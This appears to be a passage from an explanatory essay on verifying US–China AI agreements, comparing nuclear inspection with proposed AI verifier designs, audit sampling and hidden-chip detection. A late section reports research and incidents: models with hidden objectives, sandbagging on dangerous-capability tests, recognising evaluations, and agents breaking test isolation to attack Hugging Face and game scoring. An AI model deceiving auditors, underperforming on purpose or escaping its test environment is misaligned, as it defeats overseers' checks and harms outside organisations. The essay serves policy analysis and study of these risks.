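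Baker also found no known major failures in the strongest system for each type of nuclear treaty. But he knows of few serious attempts to cheat those systems, and a successful violation might have gone undetected. The weaker systems did fail. Iraq came close to building a bomb by 1991 while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. A limited system for AI could fail in the same way before anyone had time to improve it. Baker's optimism also depends on inspection methods that protect secrets at an acceptable price, which engineers still have to develop.

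The greatest difference is in what the instruments have to measure. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years and emits gamma rays of the same energies in Russia as in America. Its owner can shield it or swap it for something else, but can't alter how it decays. An inspector who misses a container this year can measure it next year and get nearly the same result.

A training run leaves almost no physical trace. Once it ends, the chips are much as they were before, and the heat has gone. The prover's own computers wrote the files that remain. The finished weights are some evidence, but the prover chooses which weights to show and can keep a better model to itself. A verifier therefore has to observe the computing while it takes place, with sensors on the right chips.

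The informal 1 per cent standard would not work for AI chips either. In a hypothetical country with five million chips, 1 per cent is 50,000, five times as many as the state in the original example used for its declared run. A loss of that many chips could be enough for a serious violation, even though a 1 per cent loss would hardly matter in a store of plutonium.

Defenders of the analogy can point out that a verifier could rerun part of a declared training run to check whether its owner described it correctly, whereas nobody can remake a warhead for that purpose. Rerunning could replace the stable physical properties that warhead inspectors rely on. But the rerun must happen on a machine that has access to the prover's secrets and that the verifier trusts, so the engineers would again have to settle who examines the machine last.

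## Current designs for an AI verifier and tests of their weak points

Warhead inspectors never settled who should examine the measuring equipment last, and engineers now designing AI verifiers start from that problem. Three of their four main designs rely on a machine that both states trust: a shared AI model, a jointly guarded cluster of chips, or a guard processor attached to every AI chip. In the fourth, each state uses only its own computers, and nothing but light passes between them. That design probably suits rivals best, and it needs no jointly built computer.

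| Design | What enters | What leaves | What both states must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared AI model | Both states' secret records | One answer from an agreed list | The model and the sealed machine that runs it |
| Guarded cluster | Code, data and weights for a sample of declared jobs | Whether the rerun matched the declaration | Every chip in the cluster and the guards around it |
| Guard processor (flexHEG) | The memory or traffic of the AI chip beside it | A signed statement, or a block on a forbidden operation | The processor's design, its factory and its tamper-proof case |
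| Separate computers | A copy of the network traffic, and later a sample of the full records | Fingerprints, then a verdict in an agreed format | Glass fibre, simple sensors and physical inspection |

### A shared model that gives only agreed answers

Suppose two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing how much they have. Cryptographers solved this in the 1980s with a protocol the two can run themselves. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) suggest giving both amounts to an AI model instead. The millionaires would agree beforehand on the model, the exact question, the form of the inputs and the only two permitted answers, "first" and "second".

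This design is needlessly elaborate for comparing two numbers. It becomes useful for questions that nobody can write as a formula, such as whether a training log fits a declaration. Of the four designs, it is the closest to a full AI judge.

Shumailov and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind set three conditions. The model must keep nothing from one case to the next. Both parties must be able to check which model is running, what goes in and what can come out. And the model must be good enough at the task, and honest enough, for both to accept its answers. Their ideal is an openly published model built directly into a chip. The parties would X-ray the chip to compare it with its blueprints, put it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and cut the power to erase its memory. If the model could answer only with a number from 1 to 10, each answer would carry at most 3.3 bits of information.

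The limit on answers protects the secrets but doesn't make the answers true, because a rigged model could output a false "compliant" and stay within the limit. Shumailov and colleagues assume somebody has already checked the model for backdoors. Both states would want to examine the model for themselves, but publishing it would also let each practise fooling a copy.

They think that engineers could build a version today using secure enclaves, the sealed parts of processors that hide data even from the computer's owner. But the enclaves on Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips don't keep memory contents confidential or guarantee that no data remains afterwards, so the operators would have to isolate the machine and switch it off between cases. Even then, the two parties would be relying on experience with the model rather than the mathematical proof that a cryptographic protocol provides.

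Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a working prototype. To prove what it is running, their enclave calculates a fingerprint of its program, adds a fresh random number chosen by the checker, and signs both with a key locked inside the chip. The checker compares the fingerprint with the expected one and uses the random number to confirm that the signature is new, rather than a recording from an earlier, honest session.

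Duddu and He found that an enclave does not prevent leaks by itself, because a model can repeat secrets in its answers. They trained the model to resist repeating them and added a monitor that rewrites suspicious answers. They report that leaks became negligible and that the model's performance on other tasks fell by less than six percentage points. Cryptographic methods would give stronger guarantees, but they take hundreds of seconds for each token, or piece of a word. At 200 seconds a token, a model that wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning before its verdict would need about 23 days.

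The prototype suits parties such as two banks comparing lists of suspicious accounts. Duddu and He assume everyone trusts the chip's manufacturer, for example Intel or Nvidia, and leave out attacks that exploit side effects such as timing. China could hardly accept an American company's signing key as proof that the United States was complying.

### Rerunning a sample in a guarded cluster

Baker and colleagues propose that the prover declare its jobs and then hand over the code, data and weights for some of them to a small cluster that both states guard. The cluster reruns part of each of those jobs and checks whether the result matches the one declared. Power meters and other sensors in the main data centre estimate the total amount of computing, and the declared jobs have to add up to that total.

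Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this "compute accounting". The prover tries to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. The declared run used ten thousand chips for three months, or about 900,000 chip-days. If the rerun jobs and the meters together account for 94 per cent, 54,000 chip-days remain unexplained, which is as much as 600 chips could do in the same three months. The treaty would have to specify whether 600 chips matter.

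A dishonest prover would try to enlarge the unexplained part. Chips running a training job are idle much of the time, waiting for data. If the prover claims that its job kept them 30 per cent busy when it kept them 40 per cent busy, the job finished in three-quarters of the declared time and the prover can use the rest for something else. Baker and colleagues write that engineers still need ways to estimate how efficiently a given job should run and to recognise code and data written to pass a partial rerun.

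Even if engineers solve both problems, the states still need a cluster that each trusts not to leak data or report false results. Scher and Thiergart call such infrastructure "a tall order". Amodo is building a pilot system that records network traffic and reruns work on a rack of H200 chips. The pilot should show whether the method works, but a test run by one engineering firm can't show whether two hostile governments would accept the chips.

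Scher and Thiergart also describe a cruder measure that would reveal very little to inspectors. A data centre could divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast cables inside each group and a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection could carry written answers to users but not the huge volume of data that chips exchange in a large training run. Inspectors would mainly need to see the cables, so in Coe and Vaynman's terms, inspection would do little harm to the inspected state's security. The method could help show that other data centres weren't taking part in a secret training run, but it can't confirm what happened in a declared one.

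### A guard processor beside every chip

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would put a separate secure processor next to the AI chip to check its work. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared job, or control which other chips the AI chip may exchange data with. A tamper-proof case would destroy the chip if someone tried to open it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

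The guard is programmable, so the states could change the rules as AI rapidly changes, without replacing the hardware. Some of the basic functions already exist. According to *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, chips can already prove to outsiders that they are genuine and have the latest security updates. Enclaves can also show which program they are running. These proofs again depend on trusting the manufacturer.

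A flexHEG has an additional weakness because every unit has the same design. If a state altered a few units, inspectors who took some apart at random might find one, but a flaw in the shared design would be in every unit, including those that passed inspection. According to Baker and colleagues, checking whether a scan of a chip matches its published design is an unsolved problem. Researchers showed in 2013 that a factory could make a malicious change without altering the chip's visible layout, so an ordinary visual comparison would miss it.

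Because the guard can block operations, whoever gained control of it could shut down a rival's data centres during a crisis. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any use of this power. A verifier that can only observe would be easier for a government to accept.

### Two sets of computers and a glass splitter

Naci Cankaya, an engineer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, starts from the assumption that neither state will ever trust a chip that it didn't make itself. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya describes a system in which neither has to:

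1. A splitter in each monitored fibre-optic cable divides the light into identical copies. It is a piece of glass with no electronics, so both states can inspect it.
2. One copy goes to a simple recorder that belongs to the verifier. The recorder calculates a digital fingerprint of each slice of traffic and signs it.
3. The prover's own computer receives the same light and calculates the same fingerprint. It can therefore check that the recorder is sending out the fingerprint and nothing else.
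4. The prover keeps the full records. The verifier holds only fingerprints, which don't reveal the contents.
5. The verifier picks some fingerprints at random, and the prover must bring the matching records into a sealed room with no outside connection.
6. Several computers from different sources repeat the work there and check it against the rules. Only an answer in an agreed format leaves the room.

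The prover can't calculate the recorder's signature without the secret key, so the signature needs the same protection against hidden bits as a treaty sensor's signature.

Each state relies on its own electronics, while both check the glass, the cables, the people who enter and the perimeter of the building. Cankaya calls this "watching the watchers" in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*. The verifier could also run its own AI judge in the sealed room. China would not need to help train an American model that read Chinese records, provided the model could send out only an agreed answer. The states would have to negotiate the rules, the formats and how to guard the room, but they would not have to design a computer together.

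Limiting how much data can leave the room protects large secrets better than small ones. Suppose that, despite the shielding, 1,000 bits a second escaped. At that rate, a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would take about 500 years to leak, but a ten-kilobyte description of a new training method would take 80 seconds. Governments worried about stolen ideas would have to keep most such descriptions out of the room.

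Cankaya wants enough evidence to identify every calculation that a model performs for a user, because he thinks totals, such as the number of operations in a training run, are not enough to judge whether a state is complying. He has in mind rules that allow only approved models or ban particular uses, such as covert influence campaigns. Evidence this detailed would let the states change what they check without installing new equipment. Collecting it also requires much deeper access than checking a simple limit on training runs, so the prover would have more to lose if any protection failed.

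Declared training runs would be harder to check than requests to a finished model. Each request is short and mostly independent of the others, so a few chips can repeat it. In training, thousands of chips exchange results at every step, and each step starts from the weights that the last one produced. The checkers would need saved weights from just before a slice of training, and enough computing power, to rerun it. Cankaya expects the system to detect undeclared training anyway, because the traffic wouldn't match any permitted job.

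The engineering is at an early stage. Dividing the light makes each copy weaker, and Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* leaves open whether the fastest cables would then need amplifiers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO*, for which Cankaya is the contact author, estimates that a small team could develop a demonstration device in a few months. For a full system, he expects governments and companies to accept a cost below 10 per cent of the price of the monitored hardware, and preferably below 1 per cent. He calls his overview a working draft and has published it so that specialists can correct it.

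Nearly all of this work seems to be happening on one side. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports on a workshop in Berkeley where about 40 people discussed a design that does not require trusting either side's chips. They found that mainland China's community working on treaty verification for AI was "essentially nonexistent". The Soviet seismologists who helped prepare the test-ban network had years to convince themselves that its methods were sound. Chinese engineers would need a similar chance to attack Cankaya's design, and they would probably find weaknesses that his colleagues had missed.

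### What 300 audits can establish

Both the guarded cluster and Cankaya's scheme examine only a sample of the work, because repeating everything would take as much computing as the original. Suppose a share p of all jobs break the rules, and the verifier audits n jobs at random. The chance that it misses every bad job is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To find the largest share that would still escape 5 per cent of the time, set:

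(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

A run of 300 audits without a violation gives 95 per cent confidence that bad jobs make up less than about 1 per cent of the total. After 10,000 such audits, the limit falls to 0.03 per cent. The size of the data centre hardly matters as long as there are many more jobs than audits. The same arithmetic would have let the plutonium inspectors measure 300 containers out of 10,000.

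But one job may be enough for a serious violation. If a single forbidden job is hidden among 10,000, 300 audits have only a 3 per cent chance of including it. The verifier would need 9,500 audits for a 95 per cent chance. The first result still holds, because 300 clean audits make it unlikely that as many as 100 of the 10,000 jobs, or 1 per cent, are forbidden.

Part of the remedy is to sample computing time instead of jobs. A large secret training run may be only one job, but it occupies many chips for a long time. If it used 5 per cent of all chip-hours, and the verifier audited 60 chip-hours picked at random, there would be a 95 per cent chance that at least one came from the run. Repeating audits daily also makes detection more likely. If a state ran one forbidden job a day among 10,000, and the verifier audited 300 of them at random each day, the state would have less than a 5 per cent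 chance of going undetected for 100 days.

Sampling is therefore good at catching large or sustained violations but likely to miss brief ones, such as a few questions to a model about building a weapon. Cankaya argues that even a modest chance of detection can deter a state that needs its cheating to stay secret. Whether it does depends on the penalty. If the chance of detection is 3 per cent, the state's loss from being caught would have to be more than 32 times its gain from cheating undetected.

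More audits also produce more false alarms. Cankaya notes that a mismatch between fingerprints doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, faulty software or a cosmic ray that changed one bit in memory. If innocent faults spoil one audit in 10,000 and the verifier carries out 10,000 a day, its staff would see about one such mismatch a day. They might stop taking mismatches seriously, and a cheating state could pass off its own as innocent faults. Cankaya wants the states to agree on a staged investigation, with more disclosure at each stage, until they can attribute the mismatch to error or malice, but he hasn't worked out what the stages would be. Each stage would also give the verifier more access, which governments will find hardest to accept when one is accusing the other.

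### AI 2040 and the chips outside the sample

An audit can only select work that the recorders have captured, so no number of audits will reveal a secret data centre. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, tried to deal with both problems in *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), a scenario about what governments ought to do. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) is a sympathetic summary by a writer who contributed to the scenario and has recommended grants for developing the monitoring technology.

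The most detailed plan for verification between the United States and China is based on mutual inspection, with no central facility like CERN. The two countries would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find nearly all the existing ones, and move them into licensed data centres that the other side may audit. Rodriguez and Cox, who argue for the plan, say each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked, with no global regulator. They estimate that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to prepare. Harack and colleagues also think that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

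The plan's designers estimate that the two states could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a state using the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide and attributes 1.12 million to China, as reported in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). On that count, 1.5 per cent of China's chips would be almost 17,000, more than the ten thousand in the declared run.

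Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. They found that the proposals focus mostly on preventing violations in monitored data centres, and less on tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as AI becomes more efficient and a violation needs fewer chips. Satellites reliably find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Two buildings with 8,500 chips each could both fall below that limit.

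Using public records, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them, but its survey of large sites located facilities housing only 15 per cent of the total. Governments could find more with customs files, informants and inspections of chip factories. New chips are easier to track because inspectors can follow them from the factory.

A state could also try to spread its secret training over many small sites. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful decentralised training run was only about 0.1 per cent of the scale of the leading models. The essay cites this figure to reassure readers that nobody would need a licence for a laptop, but scattered chips also seem a limited threat for now. The gap could close as methods improve, so the reliability of the plan's estimate of more than a decade depends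 on its forecast of that progress.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, disputes the claim that the agreement would be "trustless". He argues that each state would still have to trust the first declarations of chips, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, the standards of evidence and the bodies that settle disputes. He adds that monitoring can show that a state has broken an obligation, but can't give a state a reason to keep accepting the agreement as its relative power changes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues more broadly that trying to follow the plan would fail to achieve its designers' goals and would destroy things the critic values.

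Friedman is right that "trustless" is too strong, although a design that removes even one item from his list makes an agreement easier. Cankaya's scheme would greatly reduce the need to trust the other side's hardware, but governments would still have to decide what counts as sufficient evidence and what happens when one of them rejects a finding.

### What tests have found in models and enclaves

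Each design also assumes that engineers can find deliberately hidden faults. Tests of this assumption have had mixed results, even against opponents far less capable than a government.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a secret goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could study the weights and the training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only question the model, failed. This suggests that rival states would have a better chance of finding a hidden goal in a verifier if both could examine its full contents than if they could only test it from outside. The test may have been easier than a real inspection, because the teams knew that there was something to find and nobody had spent years making it hard to detect.

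The UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran a harder trial, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor et al., 2025). One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and the opposing team couldn't reliably tell which ones these were. A state could prepare a new model the same way to pass a treaty's safety test, and the verifier would report the wrong result even if it ran the test perfectly.

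Tests can sometimes miss a model's abilities, even if nobody planned to hide them, if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models could tell test transcripts from real conversations. Given one of each, the best model would have ranked the test as more test-like 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human comparison group and 50 per cent for guessing. The models dated from early 2025, and today's are probably better at telling the two apart. Cankaya's recorders offer some protection, because the verifier could audit the model's behaviour in ordinary use as well as in the test.

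The evidence on enclaves is worse. In 2025, several university teams showed that people with physical access to a server and inexpensive equipment could defeat current Intel and AMD enclaves. The manufacturers replied that they hadn't designed the enclaves to resist physical attacks. That is a reasonable answer for a bank renting a computer from a large cloud company, but a verifier's machine would probably stand in a building owned by the state with the strongest reason to attack it, so its enclave would also need guards and cameras.

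An AI verifier might also cause trouble without being told to by a government. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, supposedly isolated from one another during a security test, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concluded that the main purpose was to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

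None of these agents was working as a treaty verifier, and they had tools that a verifier wouldn't need. Still, the incidents support the strict conditions set by Shumailov and colleagues, who give the model no memory of earlier cases and no outside connection. Letting the model run programs and search other computers might help it investigate suspicious records and find more violations, but neither state could be sure what else it was doing.

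### Two detectors at CERN

The cross-checks in Cankaya's scheme resemble a well-tried method that physicists use to catch false results, in which separate teams look for the same thing with different equipment. The Large Hadron Collider has two large general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS, which differ in design and are run by separate teams. In July 2012 both teams announced a new particle, the Higgs boson, at nearly the same mass. In December 2015 both reported a small surplus of photon pairs that might have come from another particle. The surplus disappeared from both experiments after they collected more data the following year.

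If each detector had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a particular false signal and their errors were independent, the chance of both producing it would be one in a million. Independence is a realistic assumption here because nobody is trying to fool the detectors. The rivalry between the teams also helps, since each would be glad to find the other's mistake. No member state gains from a false result, and a team that announced one would suffer when the other failed to confirm it.

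In an AI agreement, the prover gains from a false "compliant" result. The verifier may gain from a false "not compliant" result, for instance if it wants an excuse to leave the agreement. The two machines' errors also might not be independent, because a state could design one deception to fool both, especially if they used the same type of chip.

These opposed interests can still make agreement more convincing. Suppose each state's computer repeats a job in the sealed room. If both find that the job was permitted, the verifier's own machine has confirmed the answer the prover wanted, and if both find a violation, the prover's machine has confirmed the accusation. The two machines could agree on a false answer only if a fault or deception affected both.

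When the computers disagree, the states can have a third machine repeat the calculation, which is similar to collecting more data. The fingerprints fix what the records contained, and with identical settings the calculation has one right answer. An AI model's judgement that a log looks suspicious can't be settled this way, because a third model would only add another opinion, and a government that disliked it could ask for a fourth. The states could therefore use AI models to choose which records to audit and, wherever possible, base the finding on a calculation that either state can repeat.
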